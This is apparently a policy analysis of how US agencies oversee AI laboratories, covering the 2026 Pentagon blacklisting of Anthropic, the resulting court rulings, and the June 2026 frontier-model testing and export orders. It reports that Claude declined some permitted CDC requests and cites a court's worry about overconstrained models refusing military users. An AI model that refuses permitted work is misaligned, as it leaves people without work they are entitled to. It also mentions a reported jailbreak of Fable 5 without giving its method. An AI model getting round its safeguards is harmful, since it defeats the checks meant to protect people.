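The zone exists only because the principals must agree before they can act. If one of them can act alone, the laboratory has to consider that principal's own position. Suppose the Pentagon will drop any laboratory below 80 on the scale of military use. The laboratory can still choose 45, but it will lose its Pentagon contracts. Whether it stays at 45 depends on how much the contracts are worth and how strongly its leaders and staff feel about military use.

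Now suppose that a House committee, which can act without the Senate or the president, will also investigate any laboratory above 50. A laboratory at 50 or below loses its contracts, one at 80 or above gets investigated, and one in between suffers both. A compromise is therefore the worst choice, although the same middle position was safe when the principals could only act together.

Both situations exist in the United States. A laboratory has a wide zone of discretion on questions that only a statute could settle, such as whether every new model must pass a government test. It has no such protection against supplier exclusions, export licences or subpoenas.

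The zone may describe the Pentagon's freedom better than the laboratory's. If the defence secretary excludes a supplier and the president approves, Congress can reverse the decision only by passing a law that the president would probably veto. The courts can reverse it without anyone's agreement, but only if the exclusion broke the law.

### Who pays for the inspection?

A principal can't use any of its powers well unless it knows what the agent is doing, and finding out costs money. Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, showed that two principals can know too little about the agent even if they want exactly the same thing.

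In one model, an agency carries out a project for two congressional committees. Only the agency knows how difficult the project is, and it has an incentive to exaggerate. The committees therefore demand less of any agency that claims its project is hard, so that an agency with an easy project has no reason to lie. Each committee lowers its demands without allowing for the other's reduction, so together they lower them twice as much as a single overseer would, and the agency works less hard. *A Complete Characterization of Equilibria in Common Agency Screening Games* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2016) finds that this distortion grows in proportion to the number of principals. But if an audit reveals how hard the project is, the distortion disappears and two committees can do as well as one.

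Gailmard assumes both committees learn the result of any audit, whoever paid for it. Suppose the truth is worth 20 to each committee and a perfectly reliable audit costs 25. The audit is worth 40 to them together, but neither will pay 25 to gain 20, so no audit takes place. A committee that also expected 6 worth of good publicity from the investigation would pay for the audit.

Better audits can leave the principals worse off. Suppose learning the truth is worth 20 to each of two committees, and an audit costs 4 and discovers the truth 70 per cent of the time. If one committee has ordered an audit, a second audit has a 21 per cent chance of succeeding where the first fails. That chance is worth 4.2 to the other committee, so it orders one too. Together they have a 91 per cent chance of learning the truth, and their combined gain after costs is 28.4. If audits instead succeed 75 per cent of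 the time, a second is worth only 3.75 to the committee ordering it, so only one takes place. The chance of learning the truth falls to 75 per cent and the combined gain to 26. Gailmard also found that making oversight a larger part of the committees' work widens the range of costs at which they do too little of it, because each still ignores what its audits are worth to the other.

Whether this free-riding occurs in an AI project depends on who sees the results of oversight. A committee's public report on a laboratory helps every other committee, so each has a reason to let another write it. But governments often protect secret programmes by compartmentation, which limits information to named people who need it, whatever their rank or clearance. If the NSA tests a model and keeps the result to itself, no other body can free-ride on the test. The other bodies must duplicate it if they can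 get access to the model, and otherwise remain uninformed.

An agent's effort also depends on what its overseer can see. *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) studies an overseer that can veto an agency's new rules but can observe only some of the work behind them. The veto can improve the rules, but the agency puts too much effort into the work the overseer sees and too little into the rest. A laboratory facing a release decision is similarly tempted to focus on the tests it knows the government will run. The temptation is weaker under the American testing scheme of June 2026, which gives the testers no veto.

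### Why several overseers might be better than one

The theory so far mostly favours a single principal. Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, give a reason to prefer several: regulators may be corrupt or too close to the firms they regulate.

Suppose a laboratory may have two faults. Hiding one is worth 10 to the laboratory if it is the only fault, but hiding both is worth 40, because a clean record wins it a large contract. A single inspector who discovers both can ask for up to 40 to keep quiet, so the government must offer him at least 40 to keep him honest. If two inspectors instead check for one fault each, and neither knows what the other has found, an inspector who wants to be sure that the laboratory will accept his price can't ask for more than 10, because his fault might be the only one. The government can then keep both inspectors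 honest for a total of 20.

The protection depends on the inspectors making what Laffont and Martimort call safe offers, which the firm would accept whatever else it was hiding. A bolder inspector might ask for 30 and hope that the laboratory had both faults. The protection also depends on the inspectors being independent of each other. The NSA and CAISI both ultimately answer to the president, and if the pressure to ignore a fault comes from him, two inspectors may be no harder to silence than one.

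Duplication may also protect against honest mistakes. If one test misses a dangerous flaw 20 per cent of the time, two independent tests will both miss it only 4 per cent of the time. But people who know that somebody else is checking may be less careful. If each tester relaxes enough to miss half the flaws, both will miss 25 per cent of them, which is worse than the 20 per cent missed by one careful tester. With these numbers, duplication helps only if each tester's miss rate stays below about 45 per cent.

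*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting 2003) added agents' strategic reactions to the study of duplication. A principal decides how many agents should handle a task, and the agents, who may dislike its aims, decide how hard to work or what policy to pursue. Duplication can help a principal whose agents disagree with it, since one may do what another won't, but it helps less if one of them already shares its aims. Agents may also leave the work to each other, which can make several of them less effective than one.

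Ting's model has one principal with several agents, the reverse of a laboratory that answers to several principals, but it fits the government's side of an AI project quite well. If one of the Pentagon's four laboratories refuses a use, the department can turn to the other three, so each refusal carries less weight than it would if the government had merged the laboratories into one project. This duplication only helps if the others don't refuse too. Laboratories that hire from the same pool of researchers may well have similar objections, just as models trained in similar ways may share a flaw.

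### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume the principals make their offers once and at the same time. Real agencies watch each other and respond, but this may not change the results much. Gailmard cites later work by Martimort in which similar distortions appear when principals make offers in turn.

It matters more that the models treat the principals' preferences and powers as fixed. A laboratory can lobby Congress, brief officials who understand the technology less well than it does, or hire their former staff, and so may shift the president's or the Senate's position on the scale. An ordinary government bureau can do some of this, but it can't donate to campaigns or sue the department it works for.

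The models also keep the principals separate, but the president can merge several of them into one by settling a dispute himself. The formula then suggests that the laboratory faces stronger incentives, and the zone of discretion suggests it has less freedom from the executive. However, if the president and the laboratory are hiding the same thing, the government again has only one inspector.

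## What happened when the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic?

In early 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tried to punish Anthropic for refusing to change its terms. The rest of the government followed the department's lead for only a few weeks. Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the facts that neither side disputed and then rules mostly for Anthropic.

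### Two limits in a $200 million agreement

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. The Pentagon's counter-intelligence agency vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it for Top Secret work, and in July 2025 the department's AI office signed the two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some kinds of intelligence collection. They still ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without a human deciding to.

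Lin found that Anthropic could not enforce these limits in practice. The company could not see what the military typed into Claude, and it could not alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

In the autumn of 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services, so an exception for Anthropic would have gone against his policy.

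Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, argued about the terms by email from December to March. Amodei defended the limit on unsupervised killing on the grounds that Claude was not reliable enough for it, which the Pentagon could test and a better model might change. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI makes it possible to watch Americans in ways that existing law was not written to address. Anthropic was therefore trying to forbid by contract something that Congress had not clearly forbidden by law.

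### The case for "all lawful uses"

The Pentagon objected to Anthropic deciding how the military could use its AI, and it could object without wanting to do either of the things Anthropic had forbidden. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to a story carried by WFMD. Voters can remove the president and members of Congress if they dislike how the military behaves, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported.

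Phrases such as "mass surveillance" also pose a practical problem, because they are vague and somebody has to decide the doubtful cases. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael described it as a demand for an approval role in military operations. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation, although Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to it.

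Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told an appeals court in May that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines" beyond Anthropic's existing two, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the Pentagon in court, agreed that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he objected to an essential supplier that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

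These are good reasons for the Pentagon not to buy Claude. Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch suppliers. Hegseth said he had many other vendors to choose from. The two sides argued in court over whether he could do more than switch vendors.

### The ultimatum and the two designations

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the whole government, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

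Lin later concluded that these threats were inconsistent, because one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was essential. But a department that depends on a supplier it distrusts might reasonably consider either replacing the supplier or compelling it. Still, the threat of compulsion makes it hard to believe that Hegseth feared sabotage, since forcing a suspected saboteur to keep supplying software could endanger troops.

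Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave the Pentagon and other agencies that relied on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk and that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute allowed him to order such a boycott.

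The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws. 10 U.S.C. 3252, which dates from 2010, lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems because of the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives a similar power to the head of any agency. It covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", so the government does not have to show that the supplier is an enemy.

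Challenges under the laws also go to different courts. Those under the 2018 law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 9 March, Anthropic filed a case there and asked Lin's court to strike down the designation under the 2010 law and the two February orders.

The evidence behind the 2010 designation was a four-page memo that Michael wrote on 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Michael argued that AI models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic had grown hostile, and that it might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael said a 2025 reorganisation had given his office that job for AI. Either way, the man negotiating with the company wrote the assessment instead of the under secretary, who also answers to the intelligence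 director.

On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei to say that he thought they were "very close" to a deal.

### How the rest of the government behaved

The civilian agencies obeyed Trump quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, and the Office of Personnel Management cut off Claude on the day of his post. The next day, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it. The State Department told staff in an internal message to cancel everything with Anthropic "per POTUS", and the Treasury announced on Monday that it was doing the same. More than a hundred of Anthropic's business customers contacted the company with worries, and Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

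This united front did not last. On 26 March Lin suspended Trump's ban, Hegseth's boycott and the 2010 designation. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the 2018 designation, because it thought financial harm to one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. As a result, according to MeriTalk, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could work with the company, and defence contractors could use Claude for anything except Pentagon work.

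On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and later gave some government partners access for defensive work. According to press reports that Anthropic filed in Lin's court, the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos, and the White House budget office was preparing rules so that other agencies could too. The claims about the NSA and NASA come from this press coverage, not from agency records. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain why it would work with a company it considered so dangerous.

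If the reports are right, an agency inside the Defense Department adopted Mythos, a new Anthropic model, while the department's own designation was in force. The six-month phase-out could explain why military units kept using Claude, but it doesn't easily explain why the agency would start using Mythos.

On 17 April, seven weeks after Trump's post, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on Mythos. Anthropic's head of public sector called the talks "productive and constructive" in a declaration to the court. In May, Michael distinguished Mythos from the blacklisting, telling CNBC it was "a separate national security moment" for the whole government because it could find and repair software flaws, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). CNBC also reported that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models to support operations in the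 Iran war after the contract talks collapsed.

Kelley and DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* that technology officials at other agencies had no clear direction from the White House on how to obtain Mythos or put it on their networks. Their account, published on 10 June, relies on unnamed "people familiar" with the matter. Two days later, the Commerce Department imposed its export order on the newer Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

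A court had suspended the old order to some of these agencies, no new order had replaced it, and they had heard that the NSA was using the model, so it would be wrong to describe all the agencies as rivals.

### Two courts, two answers

Lin issued her final ruling on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The appeals court was reviewing a different designation under a different law, so its ruling did not overturn Lin's.

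| Question | Judge Lin, for Anthropic | D.C. Circuit majority, for the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| What did the court review? | The 2010 designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott | The 2018 designation |
| Was Anthropic a supply-chain risk? | No. The 2010 law is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not open disagreement about a contract | Yes. Anthropic's restrictions could make Claude fail in military operations |
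| Why did the government act? | To make a public example of a critic | To secure a contract term it considered essential |
| Was the process fair? | No. Anthropic had no chance to correct mistakes about its technology beforehand | Yes. Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to object |
| How much should judges defer? | A great deal, but not without evidence of a real risk | The president and the secretary must balance the risks |

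In her finding on free speech, Lin applied a two-part test. Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the punishment, and the government then had to show it would have taken the same action without them. She thought the posts of 27 February and Michael's memo, which complained about Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", satisfied the first part.

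The government replied that Anthropic's refusal of the clause would have been enough on its own. Lin pointed out that the two limits had been in place for years while the Pentagon cleared and praised the company. The government had also told her that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If so, signing the contract would not have removed the supposed risk.

The government had also stopped defending Michael's original warning that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation, after Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models. It still argued that a new version could contain hidden changes. Lin answered that many suppliers could tamper with an update, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. She also criticised Hegseth for sending six congressional committees identical letters that lacked the legally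 required explanation of why milder measures would not work.

Anthropic won only part of its case. Lin rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers and found that several agencies, including NASA and Commerce, had taken only interim steps. She also confirmed that the Pentagon could choose another AI supplier.

The D.C. Circuit majority relied less on the idea of sabotage. It reasoned that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The judges also noted a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in a military operation that was under way. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly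 constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

The government had cited one such refusal to Lin. In 2025 Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, not the government version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Lin saw this as a technical fault that nobody had introduced maliciously. But a refusal causes an officer the same problem whatever the supplier intended, so the majority's concern is harder to dismiss than Michael's original one.

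Both courts agreed that models like Claude are hard to predict. Lin reasoned that this could not justify singling out Anthropic, because every laboratory's model is a black box. The majority judges, however, were more worried about an unpredictable model from a company that was also determined to restrict its use. That determination distinguishes Anthropic from a supplier that accepted the clause, but less sharply than the label suggests, because every leading laboratory trains its models to refuse some requests.

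The two rulings conflict less than the headlines implied. A wish to secure a contract term can explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic from its own systems, but not why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude or why a defence contractor should stop using it for unrelated work. Those wider measures were before Lin, not the D.C. Circuit. The courts do conflict on the motive for the March designations. Lin examined many emails and posts showing how the decision came about, and her explanation of the timing seems more convincing. The D.C. Circuit majority's strongest point is that the Pentagon might have excluded Anthropic anyway.

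Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse describes her dissent as depending on the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Since she would have ruled for Anthropic, she presumably thought the company didn't meet that definition.

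### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), saying that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

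The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no broadly significant legal question for the full court to settle (Foretek, 2026). That position may be hard to maintain, since refusing a single clause led to the exclusion of one of the country's leading laboratories.

Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. But *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case* (Lotshaw, 2026) reports that on 2 December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that let the administration expand fast-track deportations. Four judges said that new government disclosures had made the facts in that case outdated, so the decision is weak evidence of what the court will do in Anthropic's. The court had not announced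 a decision on Anthropic's petition by 4 December.

The Pentagon has not softened its position. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, and the next day Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker. He said its terms also forbade battlefield management and weapons development, a longer list than the two limits Lin recorded in the negotiations. The interview annoyed some of the president's supporters, including Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, who complained on his show that officials needed to coordinate their messages better while the shares were falling.

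### What the conflict did to the government's control

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic without help from Congress, the civilian agencies or the intelligence director, but it could not make the company change its terms. More than nine months after the ultimatum, Anthropic had lost most of its military business and the Pentagon still had no version of Claude on the terms it wanted. The department could tolerate this stalemate because it had other suppliers, including OpenAI, which announced a deal within hours of the break.

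The harm to Anthropic depended on how many principals joined in the punishment. Exclusion by the Pentagon alone threatened its defence revenue. Trump's order threatened its place in every agency, and Hegseth's boycott threatened its business with every military supplier. Lin struck down those two measures. Trump could make the agencies comply within days, but he did not keep them complying once the government wanted Mythos.

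The government's later dealings with Anthropic also weakened its legal position. Lin used the April talks and the reported use of Mythos as evidence that officials did not regard the company as a saboteur. Michael answered that Mythos was a separate matter. This is plausible as policy, because the government may want a company's help in repairing software without wanting its terms to apply on the battlefield, but it didn't fit a designation that described the whole company as a threat. When several parts of the state deal with the same laboratory, one part's actions can become evidence against another.

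Anthropic gained less from the divisions within the government than it might seem. It had a cooperative White House meeting in April and received an export order from the Commerce Department in June, but learned from neither what the Pentagon would accept. Its customers were confused too, because a company could use Claude in work for one federal agency and have to remove it from work for another.

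Nobody settled the question that started the dispute. Amodei thought the law on surveillance had fallen behind the technology, and Hegseth thought a supplier should not fill the gap. If both were right, it was up to Congress to fill it. Lin noted that Congress had not even asked the Pentagon for more information after receiving Hegseth's letters.

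## Who decides whether a frontier model can be released in the United States?

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about how the military could use a model the company already sold. In the spring of 2026, other parts of the government began arguing about whether officials should examine frontier models, the most capable new models, before they go on sale. No federal law requires a developer to get permission to release a model, so the company normally decides. In June, however, the commerce secretary took Anthropic's newest public model off the market for more than two weeks with a single letter.

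### The order Trump declined to sign

The Commerce Department was the main government tester until that spring. CAISI had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations, some on models that companies had still not released, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. In early May it announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, as Axios reported in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

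The intelligence agencies wanted a larger role. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role in voluntary AI* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that they and Commerce disagreed about who should evaluate models. Anthropic's Mythos had strengthened the agencies' case, because a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws can also be used for hacking, and the NSA knows more about hacking than Commerce does. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official said that government testers used to need a lot of "hand holding" from the companies but now felt ready to examine models themselves.

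A draft executive order that circulated in May would have let the government study new models for 90 days before their public release, if the developer agreed. The NSA would have run classified evaluations, and the Treasury would have arranged for AI companies to share information with people defending banks, hospitals and other essential services.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called off the signing a few hours beforehand, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" and that the order might hurt American companies competing with China. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI adviser until earlier in the year, had raised objections with him directly, according to several media reports cited by Business Standard. Other technology leaders reportedly called the president too (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing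 AI Cyber Threats*).

Trump signed a reduced version of the order in private on 2 June, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's summary. It cut the review period from 90 days to at most 30. The companies had reason to complain about the longer period, because a rival could release a better model during a 90-day delay. The order also left out compulsory government approval, which officials had considered. If the reports about Sacks are right, a former official had more influence on the result than some of the departments that would have to carry it out.

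### How the June order works

Under the Federal Register text, the Treasury, the Defense Department (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) had 60 days to design the scheme. They had to consult the White House chief of staff (through the national cyber director), the president's science adviser and Commerce (through the director of NIST). The May draft did not include the NIST director's role, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Commerce had been testing models for nearly two years, and the order made it an adviser on testing.

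The departments first had to create a classified set of tests to measure how well a model can carry out cyber operations. They then had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. Read strictly, that phrase lets him set only the threshold, but most commentators think it also lets him decide whether a particular model has crossed it. He has the final say under either reading, because the threshold largely determines which models are covered.

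Developers participate voluntarily. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would be covered, and the order calls for rules to protect the developer's secrets if it hands the model over. The 30 days come before trusted partners get the model. Companies sometimes give partners access weeks before the public, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April, so the government can have weeks of additional notice before a public release.

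The developer and the government can also choose the trusted partners together. The law firm A&O Shearman noted in *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) that the order contains no criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model with strong hacking abilities is valuable to a bank or a software company, so officials could do a firm a considerable favour by choosing it.

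A developer can refuse all this and still release its model, but it has no say over the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, complained that the NSA decides "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest", according to Breaking Defense (2026). The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The label itself doesn't forbid anything, although a company whose model has it might reasonably worry about what else the government could do.

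The scheme has some large gaps. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service also warned that 30 days might be too short to find a model's risks, and that storing sensitive details of many models in government systems could attract spies.

The deadline for the voluntary AI testing framework was Saturday 1 August. The White House announced the following Monday that the framework was final, but did not publish the document or the testing metrics, or say when companies would start using it (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not released the document by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

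Officials told developers in August that the scheme would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. On the same day Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said he wanted American open-source AI to become "the preferential adoption by planet Earth", as Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported. The exclusion is hard to justify on security grounds. A company can repair or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall one that people have downloaded, so the best time to find a problem with an open-weight model is before its release. The exclusion does less harm while open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones, as they usually have been.

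### Who gained when CAISI stopped publishing?

In the days after Trump signed the order, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, attributes this to unnamed people familiar with the matter. The White House had already made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, but without publishing the results.

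The Journal's sources saw the order as a win for Cairncross and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who had both pushed to give security more weight in testing. Some officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order created a new group to do CAISI's job. The White House denied any split and praised his work. But the section on AI threats in Trump's 5 June memorandum lists security officials and leaves out CAISI, so the change went further than a pause in publishing.

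CAISI was easy to sideline. Congress has never written its duties into law, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he started, and some officials thought this was because of the feud with Anthropic. His successor held the job for a few months.

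OpenAI took CAISI's side. In an early June policy blueprint, it called for giving the unit more money and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated tests and already had relationships with the leading companies. OpenAI probably had commercial reasons as well. It had negotiated its own agreement with CAISI and knew how the unit worked, whereas analysts told the Journal that companies might fear security officials would call a model risky and slow its release. Unlike a secret report, a favorable public report from a civilian tester can also reassure customers.

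Sacks disagreed with both sides. He and other White House advisers warned that excessive testing could slow companies down, whether the NSA or CAISI did it.

CAISI could keep its test questions classified and still publish the scores. There are good reasons to hide the questions. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning that they do well on the test without being equally good at the real task. A public set of hacking exercises would also be useful to hackers. But secret scores don't help the other bodies that have to make decisions about the same laboratory. Senator Ted Budd asked about the halt in a letter published by his office, *CAISI Letter* (2026).

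The NSA also wants to use the models it judges. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that "we want access to all the models" (Defense One, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). Defense One also cited New York Times reporting that the agency was testing Mythos on the defences of US military networks and testing how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A skill that makes a model dangerous to release may make it more valuable to the NSA, so the agency has an incentive to get such a model early and less incentive to warn the public about it.

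The government later renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The centre still does public work. In October it worked with the NSA and CISA to develop ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing, including reporting those incidents to the government (ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*). That month Scale published a 600-question chemistry test developed with the centre and ran it on about 30 frontier models. So the civilian and intelligence testers can work together on guidance, even if they have competed for control of the assessments.

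### Eighteen days in June

The Commerce Department had lost ground on testing, but ten days after Trump signed the order it used a much stronger power. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested the model beforehand and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The claim rests on that one anonymous source, and Reuters did not name the office that gave the approval. No agency had the legal power to approve a model, so the approval could not bind other agencies.

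A researcher at Amazon, which has invested heavily in Anthropic, then reported a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, passed the report to the government (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), his point of contact was Bessent, the treasury secretary, who doesn't directly oversee AI testing. Neither account of how the warning arrived mentions CAISI or the NSA.

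Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, issued the export order of 12 June in a letter to Dario Amodei, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other hostile countries would use the models. That may help explain why the ban covered all foreign nationals. Intelligence officers don't open accounts in their own names, so they could easily have evaded a ban on Chinese and Russian spies alone.

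Anthropic, the company with the most to lose, claimed that other models had the same minor weakness. On 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, also objected to the restrictions, signing an open letter that asked Lutnick and Cairncross to lift them. If Anthropic was right, taking away its models did little to stop attackers and deprived defenders of a good tool.

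Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day. Cairncross, the cyber director, joined a working meeting at Commerce on 15 June, and Lutnick held regular calls with the company. The executive order had given Cairncross influence over testing, but he had to help negotiate the end of a ban that rested on another department's powers.

The ban also affected the government. By 24 June, parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). The order was aimed at foreigners and was presumably not meant to take a tool away from an American spy agency. But the NSA director, who had just gained the final say on which models are covered, had no way to ensure that his own staff could use one.

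On 26 June Lutnick partly relented. In a new letter he allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of companies and government agencies, including their foreign employees, and to let its own foreign employees use it. The list resembled the "trusted partners" in Trump's order, except that Anthropic needed a licence to release the model to anyone else. Commerce lifted the remaining limits on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

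### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick confirmed in his letter that the order was based on the part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used that power before.

Export law also covers some transfers of information within the United States. If a company in California gives controlled technical information to a Chinese engineer in the same office, the law treats it as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export, and it is why the order could apply to Anthropic's staff.

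But most of Anthropic's customers never receive the model. They send questions to a data centre, where the model runs, and get answers back. The weights, the numbers that make the model work, stay on the company's servers. Experts told Reuters that export regulations don't control this kind of remote access. Reddie is less sure. He thinks the regulations look broad enough at first glance, and notes that Commerce has signalled for years that it thinks they cover advanced AI, but whether access counts as a transfer is still open to debate.

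Commerce has a strong practical argument that an intelligence officer who can use a hacking model all day may be almost as dangerous as one who has a copy of it. That is a reason for the law to cover such use, but it doesn't show that Congress covered it in 2018. The legal argument is better for Anthropic employees who can access the weights, because they have access to the technology itself and not only to its answers.

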